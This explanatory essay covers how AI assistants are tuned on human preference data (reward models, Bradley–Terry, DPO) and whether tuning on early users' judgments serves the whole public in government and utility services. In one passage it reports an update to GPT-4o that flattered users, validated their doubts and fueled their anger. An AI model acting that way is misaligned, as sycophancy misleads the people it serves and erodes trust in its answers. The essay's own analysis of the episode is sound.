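# Preference data from early AI users and public services that must serve everyone

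## How assistants are tuned on preferences, and what serving everyone means

An AI assistant is a language model that a developer has trained to answer questions and carry out requests. The first and largest part of the training uses text from the web and elsewhere. A later part relies heavily on preference data, which records how people rated the model's answers, such as with a thumbs-up, or which of two or more answers they preferred. Some of this data comes from raters, who are usually paid by the developer to compare or score answers. The rest comes from users, who in the first years of commercial assistants were the people and firms that signed up before most of the public.

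Governments and utilities now offer the same kind of assistant to whole populations. GOV.UK Chat, for example, answers questions using the British government's official guidance. A chatbot company can prosper even if people who dislike its product stop using it, but a tax office or water company has to serve those people too. This raises the question of whether behavior tuned on early users' judgments works for the whole public and, if it doesn't, who should decide how the assistant behaves.

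### From a pretrained model to an assistant

Pretraining produces a model that continues text. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) illustrates this with the opening words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The untuned Llama 3.1 405B, a large open model from Meta, continued with George W. Bush's name and then stray facts about governors, executive orders and plant breeders' rights. Tülu 3 405B, an assistant that the Allen Institute for AI built from a Llama 3.1 model, gave Bush's name and the dates of his two terms, then stopped.

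Developers get from the one to the other in stages. The outline still follows the recipe that OpenAI published for InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, describe three steps:

1. About 40 contractors wrote example answers, and OpenAI trained the pretrained model to imitate them. This set held roughly 13,000 prompts (a prompt is whatever the user types in).
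2. The contractors ranked between four and nine model answers to the same prompt, over 33,000 prompts. A ranking of nine answers yields 36 pairwise comparisons. On these OpenAI trained a reward model, a second model that predicts how highly people would rate an answer.
3. The assistant then produced answers to some 31,000 prompts, the reward model scored them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusted the assistant so that high-scoring answers became more likely. A penalty kept it from straying too far from the model of step 1, because a reward model is reliable only on answers that resemble the ones in its training data.

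Preference tuning pushes a model toward a particular tone, length, reading level and readiness to refuse, which together make up its behavioral target. If raters tend to pick the shorter of two correct answers, they set a target for length, even if nobody at the company discussed it or wrote it down. Lambert describes the preference stage as largely a matter of style, but style in this sense may well decide whether an answer is useful to someone trying to find out whether they owe the council money.

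### What the reward model learns

The standard way of turning choices into scores goes back to a 1952 paper by the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry. Their formula is

P(a preferred to b) = σ(r(a) − r(b))

Here a and b are two answers to the same prompt, P is the probability that a rater picks a, and r(a) and r(b) are the answers' rewards, each a single number. The logistic function, σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)), where e ≈ 2.718, converts any number to one between 0 and 1. If the two rewards are equal, P is 0.5. If r(a) is higher by 1, P is 0.73, and if it is higher by 2, P is 0.88. Adding ten to both rewards doesn't change P, because P depends only on the difference between them.

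Training uses the formula in reverse, to infer rewards from choices. For every recorded choice, the developer computes a loss, −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)), which is small when the chosen answer already has the higher reward. If raters picked a over b in a share p of their comparisons, and d = r(a) − r(b) is the reward gap, the average loss is −p log σ(d) − (1 − p) log(1 − σ(d)). Its slope with respect to d is σ(d) − p, so the loss is lowest where σ(d) = p, or d = ln(p/(1 − p)). Ouyang and colleagues also describe the gap as the log odds that a human labeler will prefer one answer to the other. Given enough data and a flexible enough model, the reward gap between two answers is therefore their vote share expressed as log odds.

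*The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) defines a pooled win probability as the average of all annotators' probabilities of preferring *a*. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) instead treats each rater as a random draw from a "target population of annotators". The mathematics doesn't specify who belongs to that population, so the developer determines it by choosing whom to hire and by collecting feedback from whoever happens to use the product.

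Reinforcement learning against a reward model is laborious, and many developers have taken a shortcut since Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed that one can do without the separate reward model. Direct preference optimization (DPO) starts from a known fact about step 3. At the optimum, the tuned model gives each answer a probability proportional to the starting model's probability multiplied by e^(r/β), where β is the strength of the penalty for straying. Solving this for r gives

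r = β log(tuned probability / starting probability) + a constant

The constant is the same for every answer to a given prompt, so it cancels out of the gap. What remains goes straight into the Bradley–Terry formula, and the developer can train the assistant on the comparisons directly, raising the probability of chosen answers relative to rejected ones. In experiments with models of up to 6 billion parameters, Rafailov and colleagues matched or beat the reinforcement learning route on summarization and single-turn dialogue. (Lambert thinks reinforcement learning has the higher ceiling, but would have most newcomers start with DPO.)

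The choice between the two routes makes little difference to whose preferences count. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that when raters differ, the Bradley–Terry model becomes an assumption about social choice, meaning how to combine many people's wishes into one ranking. DPO uses the same formula and so makes the same assumption.

### The other signals

Human comparisons are now one of several signals used to train assistants. In some of the 2026 recipes that Lambert surveys, a developer trains a set of specialist models (nine for Kimi K3, more than ten for DeepSeek V4) and then merges their skills into a single assistant. The training signals differ considerably in how much they depend on anyone's taste.

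Checkable rewards depend least on preference data. If a mathematics problem has a known answer, or a program has to pass a set of tests, a computer can mark the response. A computer can also check whether a response follows some instructions about form, such as a request to begin every sentence with the letter g. For prompts without a checkable answer, developers have turned to rubrics, which are lists of weighted criteria that a language model applies to each response.

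AI feedback replaces the human rater with a model, which receives two answers, often with a written principle, and picks the better one. Much of its appeal is its low cost. Lambert puts a single human preference at a dollar or more, sometimes above ten dollars per prompt, and a judgment from a frontier model at less than a cent. He describes human data as noisy but low in bias, and AI feedback as low in noise but more biased. AI feedback seems unlikely to avoid the problem of unrepresentative raters, because the judging model has usually gone through preference tuning itself, and its judgments may reflect the preferences of whoever supplied the earlier data.

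Written specifications shape a model's behavior indirectly. OpenAI publishes a Model Spec and Anthropic a constitution, which set out how each company intends its models to behave. Because the intended behavior is written down, outsiders can at least dispute it. Lambert notes that how much effort a company puts into making its models follow these documents is a major unknown.

Developers also collect feedback from people using the product, through thumbs up or down, choices between two answers side by side, and live A/B tests, in which some users get a new version while the rest keep the old one. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how this feedback can mislead. The company had added thumbs data as an extra reward in training an update of GPT-4o, a model then used in ChatGPT. A/B tests suggested that the small number of users who tried the new version liked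 it, but some expert testers reported that its behavior felt slightly off. OpenAI launched the update in late April 2025 and began withdrawing it within days because it flattered users, validated their doubts and fueled their anger.

This episode is limited evidence, because the use of thumbs data was one change among several and OpenAI still describes the signal as often useful. But it counts against the idea that pleasing users is the same as serving them. It involved the product's own users, so the problem did not depend on applying the tuning to a different public.

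### A worked example

Take a question about how to renew a permit, and two correct answers to it. One is terse. The other sets out the procedure in plain steps. Early users supply 90% of the comparisons and prefer the terse answer 70% of the time. Everyone else supplies the remaining 10% and prefers the plain steps 80% of the time, which means choosing the terse answer 20% of the time. (The figures are invented, and chosen to make the arithmetic easy.)

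The pooled share for the terse answer is 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.65, so its learned reward is higher by ln(0.65/0.35), or about 0.62. If the same two groups each make up half of the public, the share becomes 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.45 and the gap becomes ln(0.45/0.55), or about −0.20. The plain steps then get the higher reward, even though each group's preferences are unchanged. The order flips when early users make up less than 60% of the data.

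A developer who knew the true split could correct the imbalance by reweighting, which means counting some raters' judgments more than others' so that the weighted sample matches the target population. Here, each judgment from the second group would have to count nine times as much as one from the first.

The tuned assistant also does not give the two answers in proportion to the votes. If the starting model is equally likely to give either answer, and β is set to 0.1 for illustration, the formula from Rafailov and colleagues gives the last column below.

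| Early users' share of the data | Pooled share for the terse answer | Reward gap in its favor | How often the tuned model gives it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 65% | +0.62 | 99.8% |
| 60% | 50% | 0 | 50% |
| 50% | 45% | −0.20 | 12% |

The assistant would give the terse answer 65% of the time, matching its share of the votes, only if β were 1. Real training runs stop short of the exact optimum, so the true effect is presumably less stark. Still, with a weak penalty, a moderate majority in the data leads the assistant to give the majority's answer almost every time. The second group then gets the answer it prefers in about 20% of cases, against 70% for early users. The lower figure is the floor, meaning the quality that the worst-served group receives. An assistant that always gave plain steps would have a higher but still low floor of 30%, with early users now the worse served.

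The example depends heavily on the assumption that nothing in the prompt reveals who is asking. A reward model scores an answer in the context of its prompt, so if the second group words its questions differently, the model can learn to favor terse answers to one wording and plain steps for the other, and much of the conflict disappears. How much disappears in practice has to be measured.

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term hidden context for anything that influences a rater's choice but is missing from the reward model's input. They proved that when there is hidden context, standard reward learning ranks answers by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each answer by the average probability that raters prefer it to the alternatives. This amounts to a majority vote when there are two answers, but with more it can produce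 a ranking quite different from one based on the average benefit to people.

The paper gives a hypothetical example similar to the permit one. A company builds an assistant for college applicants and asks its customers whether they want to see information about the Pell Grant, a US aid program for low-income students. Most customers come from high-income families and would rather see something else, so training makes the assistant mention the grant less. The majority gains a little, while poorer students lose information that would have told them how to afford college. A table of percentages hides how much is at stake for each person, because someone mildly bored by unnecessary steps and someone who cannot follow the answer without them each contribute one comparison. The stakes affect the data only to the extent that they make people's choices more consistent.

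A developer also can't count on noticing the problem in the data. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, a 2026 review of the theory, restates a result by Qin and colleagues that when raters differ, pairwise comparisons alone do not reveal the groups behind them. The 90/10 mixture yields a pooled share of 65% for the terse answer, but so does a uniform population in which everyone picks that answer 65% of the time. According to the review, telling such cases apart takes rankings of three or more answers. A record of who made each choice would also help.

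### Early users, transfer and the duty to serve

Early users are the people and firms who started using commercial AI assistants before most of the public did. The term refers only to when they started, not to their age, income or skill, though all of these may well correlate with early use.

The InstructGPT paper gives a rare description of a model's early users. For most of the project, OpenAI admitted customers from a waitlist that began with its own employees. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that this tilted the group toward the company's networks. More than 96% of the training data was in English. The raters were mostly English speakers living in the United States or Southeast Asia, and they agreed with one another about 73% of the time. Customers also determined which questions the training covered. Nearly 46% of the prompts asked the model to generate text, while 2.6% asked it to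 answer a question from a supplied passage, which is roughly what an assistant working from official guidance has to do.

These figures are from 2022. Feedback today surely comes from a much wider public, but outsiders can hardly check how wide. Lambert reports that, as of 2026, no open model has been released with both fully open human preference data and an account of how its developer collected them. The 90% in the worked example is therefore an illustration, not an estimate.

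Transfer is the degree to which behavior tuned on one group's preferences works as well for another group. It can be high for one feature of an answer, such as accuracy, and low for another, such as length.

Ouyang and colleagues ran a small test of whether the tuning reflected preferences beyond those of the original raters. They hired a second set of raters who had produced none of the training data, and these raters preferred InstructGPT to the untuned GPT-3 at about the same rate as the original raters did. This is evidence that the tuning captured more than the quirks of 40 people. But the new raters came from the same vendors, and asking people to compare a tuned model with an untuned one is a weak test of whether they share preferences. Lambert still lists as an open question whether preferences collected from paid workers transfer to the product's users.

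A universal service obligation is a duty to serve everyone in an area or category on fair terms, including those who are costly to serve. A familiar example is delivering letters to a remote farm at the ordinary price. The law on these duties varies by country and sector. If an assistant has such a duty, how well it serves the worst-served users matters as well as how well it serves users on average.

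There are three main views on what a public body should do with an assistant tuned on other people's preferences. The first is that the tuning carries over to the public, because most of what raters and early users rewarded is what nearly anyone would want from an answer. The second is that the body must ask the whole public, because no sample of volunteers and contractors can represent people who were never in it. The third is that the service should aim to meet the body's legal duties, and that the preferences of any group of users are at most evidence of whether it has.

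## The case that one tuning can serve everyone

The view that tuning carries over to the whole public depends on two claims, both of which can be true even if people differ. The first is that raters and early users mostly rewarded things almost anyone would want, such as a correct answer to the question asked. The second is that the personal tastes they also rewarded do other people little harm. One tuning can still produce different styles of answer, since a model can adapt to how a question is worded. If all this is right, a council can take a commercial assistant roughly as it comes, connect it to local guidance, and spend the re-tuning budget on something else.

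### Who uses chatbots now

The worry about early users weakens as later users join them, and many have. In a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 US adults in February 2026, 49% said they use chatbots (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026, *Americans and AI 2026*), up from 33% in 2024 (Pew Research Center, *About half of U.S. adults now use AI chatbots*). The comparison is slightly rough because Pew changed the wording in between, and in 2024 asked only people who had heard at least a little about chatbots. Faisal (2026), in *ChatGPT Passes 100 Million Paying Subscribers as OpenAI Rolls Out Dots Worldwide*, reports that ChatGPT had about 1.2 billion weekly users in December, up from more than 900 million in February. CTV News reported that OpenAI announced its first billion active users that summer, less than four years after ChatGPT's launch.

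Some of the old divides have nearly closed. Two years earlier, American men were 11 points more likely than women to use a chatbot, and now the figures are 50% and 47%. Black and Hispanic adults use them at the same rate, 49%, with White adults three points behind and Asian adults far ahead at 70%. Party makes almost no difference. Age and income still do, as these figures from Gottfried and colleagues show:

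| US adults | Use a chatbot | Have heard nothing at all about chatbots |
|---|---|---|
| Ages 18–29 | 66% | 5% |
| Ages 30–49 | 61% | 7% |
| Ages 50–64 | 42% | 11% |
| Ages 65 and over | 23% | 30% |
| Lower income | 41% | 20% |
| Middle income | 49% | 10% |
| Upper income | 66% | 4% |

In a country where one adult in five is 65 or over and people use chatbots at these rates, the over-65s make up about 9% of users (0.2 × 23/49). Their share of the feedback is probably lower still, because older users are less likely to use a chatbot every day, and daily users have more chances to give feedback. A developer could restore the balance by counting each older user's judgments a little more than twice. But then the 23% of older people who chose to use a chatbot would stand in for the three quarters who never do, and it isn't obvious that the two groups have similar preferences.

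About seven in ten American non-users told Pew they were unlikely to start within a year, and only 5% thought it highly likely. Six in ten said a lack of interest was a major reason they didn't use it, while fewer than a third cited not knowing how. More of them may start than these answers suggest, since people predict their own habits badly and use has risen in every age group since 2024. But a tax office that replaces its phone line with an assistant will have to serve uninterested people anyway, and sooner than a chatbot company would.

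The requests have broadened along with the users. Anthropic's March Economic Index (2026), a recurring report on how people use its model Claude, compared conversations from one week of February 2026 with a sample from the previous November. On Claude.ai, the consumer product, the ten most common tasks fell from 24% of conversations to 19%, and personal use rose from 35% to 42%. People were asking more about sports results, product comparisons and home repairs. Anthropic reads this as an ordinary adoption curve, where the first users bring a few specialized, high-value tasks such as coding and later users bring everything else. This broadening should help preference data transfer to public services, because a question about a broken boiler is much closer to the questions a housing office gets than a question about a Python library is.

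The shift is smaller than it first appears. Some of the coding had only moved from Claude.ai to the interface that software developers use. Personal use rose by seven points while coursework fell by seven, from 19% to 12%, partly because students were on winter break. New and more casual users did arrive around February, so the broadening is real, but the school calendar may account for a fair amount of it. Computing and mathematical tasks still made up 35% of Claude.ai conversations. The average prompt took 11.9 years of schooling to understand, down from 12.2, a small change in the right direction. Use became more concentrated across countries, as the 20 heaviest-using countries raised their share of per-person use from 45% to 48%.

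The people who use a product are also not necessarily the people whose preferences shaped it. The Index counts conversations but doesn't record which users left feedback or how much weight that feedback carried in training. Even a perfectly representative user base would therefore show only that developers could now collect representative data.

### Why longer-standing users do better

Anthropic also compared users by how long ago they had signed up, and the results are less favorable to the view. Users who had joined at least six months earlier were about 5 percentage points more likely to have a successful conversation than newer ones. Claude judged whether each conversation was successful.

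The gap may arise because experienced users bring different tasks, perhaps ones that Claude handles well. To test this, Anthropic compared experienced and newer users within the same narrowly defined task, such as valuing a particular company, and the gap shrank to about 3 points. It was about 4 points when Anthropic also held constant the model, the type of use and the country.

People may well learn with experience, but the controls can remove only the differences that Anthropic recorded, which did not include patience, technical background or skill at writing. People who signed up early may have been more successful from their first day. Unsuccessful users may also have left, and a sample of current users doesn't include them. A made-up example shows how departures alone can produce a gap. Of 100 newcomers who never improve, half succeed in 70% of their conversations and half in 50%, for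 an average of 60%. Within six months, half of the less successful group gives up. The 75 who remain succeed in about 63% of their conversations, (50 × 70 + 25 × 50)/75, so a researcher comparing them with a new group of newcomers would find a gap of about 3 points even though nobody had learned anything.

Telling these explanations apart would take a study that followed the same people from the day they joined and tracked who quit. Anthropic acknowledges both problems and expects to separate them better over time. OpenAI has published similar findings about its users. Six months after signing up, they send about 50% more messages a day and use ChatGPT for nearly twice as many kinds of work, according to TechWeb's *OpenAI：模型已覆盖全球超10亿活跃用户* (2026). But these figures measure how much people use ChatGPT, which can rise without their getting better answers. They also have the same weakness if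 OpenAI counted only the people who stayed.

Either explanation should worry a public body. If people succeed because they have practiced, someone who renews a permit once in ten years never gets the practice. If they succeed because of who they are, the assistant suits the kind of person who went looking for one. (Anthropic didn't test whether it suits them because developers tuned it on their feedback.) The gap of three to five points is modest, but it is between two groups of volunteers, so it doesn't show how people who would never have signed up might do.

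### How much of what people want is shared

A skewed user base would matter little if a retired bus driver and a software engineer, shown the same two answers, usually picked the same one. There is some evidence that people at least judge answers on similar grounds. *Learning a Canonical Basis of Human Preferences from Binary Ratings* (Vodrahalli, Wei and Zou, 2025) analyzed 18,319 votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. GPT-4o inferred the likely reasons for each vote, which produced 4,469 distinct preferences. The researchers merged those with similar meanings and dropped any that appeared in less than 1% of the data, leaving 21 categories that covered more than 89% of the original preferences. Clarity figured in 48% of votes, thoroughness in 39%, accuracy in 29% and conciseness in 15%.

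They then showed 50 paid raters pairs of answers and asked why the winning answer had won, with "other reason(s)" among the options. The raters chose that option only about 8% of the time, so the categories seem to cover most of people's reasons for preferring an answer.

This is good evidence that people describe what they want in the same terms, but much weaker evidence that they would choose the same answers. Thoroughness and conciseness are both on the list and often conflict. Two people who both want clarity can still disagree about the terse answer and the plain steps in the permit example, because what is clear depends on what the reader already knows. The 1% cutoff also necessarily excludes rare needs. And although this is the best evidence that early users want what everyone wants, it comes from early users, who were hardly a cross-section of the public. The data were in English,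 and about 37% of the votes concerned engineering, technology or computer science.

Knowing a person's background helps very little in predicting subjective judgments such as whether they will find a comment offensive. *Quantifying the Persona Effect in LLM Simulations* (Hu and Collier, 2024) examined ten collections of ratings in which people had judged such things as whether a tweet was toxic or an email polite. The raters' traits, which always included basic demographics and sometimes political attitudes or media habits, accounted for between 0.5% and 10.6% of the variation in ratings. In a similar calculation for how Americans voted for president in 2012, traits accounted for about 72%.

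*Beyond Demographics* (Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues, 2025) tested the same point further by training a language model to predict individual ratings. The dataset contained 147,297 ratings from 2,614 raters in the United States, covering intimacy, offensiveness, politeness, sentiment and the safety of conversations with AI. Giving the model a rater's age, gender, race and education improved its predictions for raters whose earlier ratings it had been trained on, but giving it an arbitrary ID number for each rater improved them much more. The four traits were of almost no use for raters who weren't in the training data. Most of the apparent benefit had come from raters whose combination of traits nobody else shared, so the traits identified them as individuals.

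These findings give some support to a single tuning. If large demographic groups had their own standards for judging text, these studies should have found them, and they mostly didn't. But the ID number could only have helped because individuals differ from one another in consistent ways, which counts against the idea that people want the same things. On this evidence, people disagree a lot, and most of the disagreement is within demographic groups.

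That would make demographic reweighting a weak remedy, and adapting to the individual a better one. A single tuned assistant can adapt somewhat, because anyone who dislikes an answer can ask for a shorter or simpler one. But asking takes some confidence, and only 6% of Americans aged 65 and over told Pew they were extremely or very confident using chatbots, compared with about three in ten of those under 30. Anthropic found that its longer-standing users were more likely to go back and forth with Claude to improve a result. A first-time user with a council tax question may take the first answer or give up.

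Rating a tweet is also rather different from choosing between two chatbots. *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026) covers the second task. Its 23,404 participants in the United States and Britain each talked to two anonymous models at once on a topic of their choice, then said which was better. After adjustment to census figures, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had a 95.6% probability of ranking first overall among the 28 models. It also led on each of the four more specific qualities participants were asked about, including reasoning and communication style. This is roughly what one would expect if people share a core of preferences.

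Rankings varied more by age than by politics or ethnicity. On average, a model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. One model from the French company Mistral ranked second among British adults under 35 and tenth among those aged 55 and over. Older participants also called 12.5% of comparisons a tie, compared with 9.7% for the youngest, which may mean that they care less about the qualities that separate these models.

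A fall of eight places doesn't necessarily mean a model's answers are bad, since many of the lower-ranked models were statistically indistinguishable. Petrova and colleagues used GPT-4.1 to assess the transcripts, and it classified about 93% of the conversations as having achieved their purpose. (All three authors work for Prolific, the company through which they recruited the raters, so they have a commercial interest in the finding that sampling matters.) Still, chatbot users differ from the public most visibly in age, and preferences also vary most by age, which weakens the case for a single tuning.

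Age matters here even though traits explained so little elsewhere, partly because the tasks differed and partly because the statistics did. Petrova and colleagues averaged roughly 2,000 comparisons or more in each demographic group, and an average over that many will reveal differences that are nearly useless for predicting what one person will say.

Nor does a small share of explained variation mean that nobody loses much. Suppose a group makes up a share p of the raters, and its average rating of some answer lies D standard deviations below everyone else's. (A standard deviation measures the usual spread of ratings, here within each group.) Group membership then explains this share of the total variance:

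p(1 − p)D² / (1 + p(1 − p)D²)

The factor p(1 − p) is small when the group is small, so a tiny group can be extremely dissatisfied with little effect on the total. Each row below gives about 7%, which is within the range Hu and Collier found. The last column assumes that ratings follow a bell curve.

| Group's share of raters | Gap in average rating (D) | Variance explained | Members who rate the answer below the others' typical rating |
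|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.56 | 7% | 71% |
| 10% | 0.93 | 7% | 82% |
| 2% | 2.00 | 7% | 98% |

In the top row, two halves of the public differ mildly. In the bottom row, one person in fifty belongs to a group in which almost everyone finds the answer worse than other people do. An analyst who saw only the 7% could not tell the two cases apart. Average satisfaction has the same defect. If an assistant satisfies 98% of people 90% of the time and the other 2% only 10% of the time, the average is still 88%.

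When p is zero, the formula gives zero whatever the value of D, so people who never rated anything contribute no variance. Neither do traits that nobody recorded. Orlikowski and colleagues used age, gender, race and education, and Petrova and colleagues used age, ethnicity and politics. Reading ability might matter more than any of these for an assistant that explains benefit rules, but it could not have shown up in either study.

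### What human ratings still decide

Developers rely somewhat less on people's votes than they once did, so unrepresentative raters matter less. They now combine human comparisons with checkable rewards, AI feedback and written specifications. The income limit for a benefit is the same whoever asks about it, so rewarding a model for getting it right involves no sampling problem. Developers can also specify that a model should use plain words with someone who seems unsure, even if no rater in the original pool would have preferred that. Tuning of this kind could serve everyone because a company decided that it should, which is a better reason to expect it to work beyond the rater pool than the hope that the contractors in it were typical.

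Anthropic describes a recent step in this direction, in which Claude autonomously trained other models to improve their scores on public benchmarks for ten categories of alignment failure, or ways a model's behavior departs from what its developers want. Claude found fixes for all ten without loss of capability. The goal was a better test score, and the work did not directly use people's ratings of responses. But preventing failures is a different task from choosing a response's tone or length.

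It is hard to tell how much the role of human ratings has shrunk overall, because a published specification doesn't show how much of a model's behavior comes from it and how much from older ratings. The argument that their role has shrunk is therefore plausible, but there is no reliable figure for the size of the change.

The argument also stops applying when both answers are correct, as in the permit example, because no test of correctness can choose between them. Preferences and test scores can differ sharply. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the clear favorite of the people whom Petrova and colleagues recruited, ranked only 13th on HELM, a set of standardized tests. A company that sells subscriptions will presumably keep caring which answers people like, and keep asking the people it can reach.

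Votes seem to be of little use for judging some qualities, whoever casts them. When Petrova and colleagues asked which of two models did better on trust, ethics and safety, 65% of the comparisons ended in a tie. The researchers suggest that these qualities seldom show in ordinary conversations. For trustworthiness, which matters a good deal to a public body, written standards and targeted tests look like a better guide than feedback from even a representative sample of users.

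AI feedback might supply the missing opinions. A judging model tends to inherit the preferences it was tuned on, but a developer could prompt it to rate an answer as, for example, a retired woman on a low income would. The results so far are discouraging. Hu and Collier added descriptions of raters to their prompts and got modest, inconsistent gains. On a set of irony judgments where raters' traits accounted for about 9% of the variation, the descriptions let models capture roughly 1% more of the variation. *Demographic Prompting at Scale* (2026) covers ratings of toxicity, politeness and similar qualities, and reports that adding more demographic attributes can reduce agreement between models and people. One would expect this if demographics carry little information about individual ratings.

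Users also still influence the end of the process, when a company decides whether to release a new version. Companies routinely run live tests, like the ones that favored OpenAI's flattering update of GPT-4o, with whoever is using the product that week.

A public body would most like to reward an outcome that neither users nor an AI judge can see, such as whether a council accepts a form. When Claude assesses whether a conversation succeeded, it can tell from the conversation whether the answer looked complete and the person seemed satisfied, but not whether the council later sent the form back. The council has that record and could in principle turn it into a checkable reward for every group it serves, including people who have never rated a chatbot's answer.

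## The case for asking the whole public

Preference tuning fits an assistant to the people who judged its answers, so people who never judged any have no influence on it. The case for asking the whole public is that a service with a duty to serve everyone therefore needs judgments from everyone, or from a sample that fairly represents the public.

The conclusion doesn't hold for every kind of judgment. For example, a representative sample of passengers is a good group to ask about train times, but not about brakes.

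### What raters are for

Whether a sample of raters has to be representative depends on the raters' role. In *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, Coyne (2026) distinguishes three roles for raters in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). They may extend the designers' judgment to cases the designers have no time for. They may supply evidence about something the designers don't know. Or they may hold authority, in which case their choice counts because of who they are, somewhat as a legislature's does.

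A company that only wants to extend its own judgment has no reason to recruit a cross-section of the public. It should hire only people who think like its staff. Coyne considers InstructGPT an example of this approach. Its developers wrote that "we are aligning to our preferences", and they screened applicants for agreement with their own judgments, using 75% as a soft cutoff.

If raters supply evidence, whom to ask depends on the question. Experts should judge whether a medicine dose is correct. Questions about what might harm people need a wide variety of raters, because people often see dangers to themselves that outsiders miss. When the question is what the public thinks, such as whether it finds a phrase offensive, the sample should normally match the population, as in an opinion poll.

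A sample must meet the highest standard when its raters are meant to have authority. Coyne argues that raters could gain that authority if they were a random or representative group and the company agreed to give their decisions real weight. He recommends this for political controversies, such as whether an assistant should say who won a disputed election or decline to answer.

Coyne would let companies decide most questions of style, because no tone is objectively correct and a company has a property interest in how its product talks. The case for asking the public would then mostly not apply to the choice between a terse answer and plain steps.

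The reasoning works for a chatbot but applies poorly to a council. Residents have a stake in how their council addresses them, but the choice of style is more than a matter of taste when one style leaves some of them unable to renew a permit. To find out whether people can follow an answer, a council has to watch them try, and it needs to include more of the people likely to struggle than a representative sample would contain.

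### Who the raters have been

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), one of OpenAI's first papers on the method, argued that when people might disagree about what a model should do, the labelers should include members of the groups it will affect. OpenAI's labelers varied in age, nationality and education, but the 21 who answered a survey were more likely to be White and American.

Later pools were also small. *WebGPT* (2021), on a model that used a web browser to answer questions, reports that 56 contractors supplied the data. Most had at least an undergraduate degree, and the five most active supplied about half.

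According to *Decoding Alignment* (2025), a review of what developers disclose, 75% of InstructGPT's contractors were under 35 and 90% had an undergraduate or master's degree. *Decoding Alignment* also reports that 53% were in Southeast Asia, but in the table that Ouyang and colleagues published, this is the share who gave their ethnicity as Southeast Asian. The percentages also make the evidence look stronger than it is. Nineteen people answered a companion survey about job satisfaction, and the ethnicity figures are consistent with the same number of respondents, so the 52.6% in the table is probably ten people.

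Google's early raters were a little more varied. *LaMDA* (2022), a paper on one of the company's first conversational models, lists the age and education of the American crowdworkers who judged whether answers were safe. About 4% were 65 or over, and 23% had no college degree.

Information about Anthropic's raters is less direct. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022) describes 324 American crowdworkers whom the company paid to provoke harmful answers, which is a different job from comparing ordinary answers. About 50 of them produced roughly 80% of the attacks. Of the 115 who answered a survey, 35% had no degree.

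Anthropic gave the people who compared answers more freedom than OpenAI did. As Coyne notes, it let them interpret "helpful" and "harmless" for themselves and didn't filter them by agreement. Lodoen and Orchard (2025), in *Ethics and Persuasion in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, put Anthropic's agreement rate at 63%, compared with about three quarters at OpenAI. The lower rate may be due to carelessness, but one would also expect it from people who are free to differ.

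These pools seem to have had too few older people and people without degrees, though they don't fit the common picture of wealthy Americans training models to be like themselves. The concentration of work among a few raters may matter just as much, because even a pool that matches the census will largely reflect five people's habits if those five do half the rating.

Outsiders know less about today's raters. *Decoding Alignment* found no further information about raters for GPT-4 or later models. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), an annual scorecard of how much AI developers disclose, reports that the average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40. It lists training data among the subjects companies are most opaque about. The two scores aren't directly comparable, because the 2025 edition added new indicators and assessed several companies for the first time, but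 the drop hardly suggests that developers are disclosing more.

OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), one of the fuller recent disclosures, describes a consultation rather than the raters behind a product. About 1,000 people in 19 countries ranked four answers to each of a set of value-laden prompts. Three answers reflected different opinions on how best to respond, and GPT-4o wrote the fourth. A model then ranked the same answers according to OpenAI's Model Spec, and people agreed with it about 80% of the time. Disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of conspiracy theories and pseudoscience.

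The 80% figure is only partly reassuring about the Model Spec. OpenAI acknowledges that the ranking model had learned from human preferences, which probably influenced how it read the document. All the participants could read English, and OpenAI chose the prompts. In Coyne's terms, the participants supplied evidence while OpenAI kept the authority, and it adopted some of the resulting proposals, deferred others and rejected the rest.

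OpenAI asked participants to score criteria for a good answer from −10 to 10 and let them add criteria of their own. The size of a score shows how much someone cares about a criterion, which the comparisons in the permit example don't measure.

### Whose opinions reward models carry

If reward models simply absorbed their raters' outlook, one might expect their scores to reflect the opinions of young graduates. Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, compared seven open reward models with Americans' answers to opinion polls. Reward models produce scores rather than answers, so Elle used their scores for every option in a question. She converted these into percentages by raising e to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum of the results for that question. The closer these percentages were to a demographic group's actual answers, the better the model matched that group.

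How well a model matched people overall depended mostly on the model. The ranking of groups by how closely the models matched them was more stable, with an average rank correlation between models of 0.67, where 1 would mean an identical order. The models came closest to people from the American South with less formal education. Elle also prompted the models to take a target group's point of view and found no evidence that this overcame the models' biases.

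This is nearly the opposite of what one would expect from a pool of young graduates, though it isn't a direct test, because the seven models weren't trained on InstructGPT's private comparisons. Part of the explanation may be that a reward model that doesn't strongly favor any option gives them all similar scores. This produces nearly even percentages, which resemble the answers of whichever group is most evenly spread. Consistent with this, groups with more extreme political views matched relatively badly. Either way, a model's opinions are a poor guide to who its raters were.

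Preference data is also only one influence on a model, alongside everything it learned in pretraining. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, gave reward models questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and scored every item in the model's vocabulary as an answer. Among ten leading models, those built on Meta's Llama ranked words about individual achievement, such as "success", higher than those built on Google's Gemma did, while the Gemma models ranked words about relationships, such as "friends", higher.

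Christian and colleagues trained small Llama and Gemma reward models on identical comparisons to test how far preference data could remove this difference. The gap narrowed during training, but removing most of it took roughly 100,000 comparisons. Reward models built on a third family, Qwen, still differed from the other two after 100,000 comparisons.

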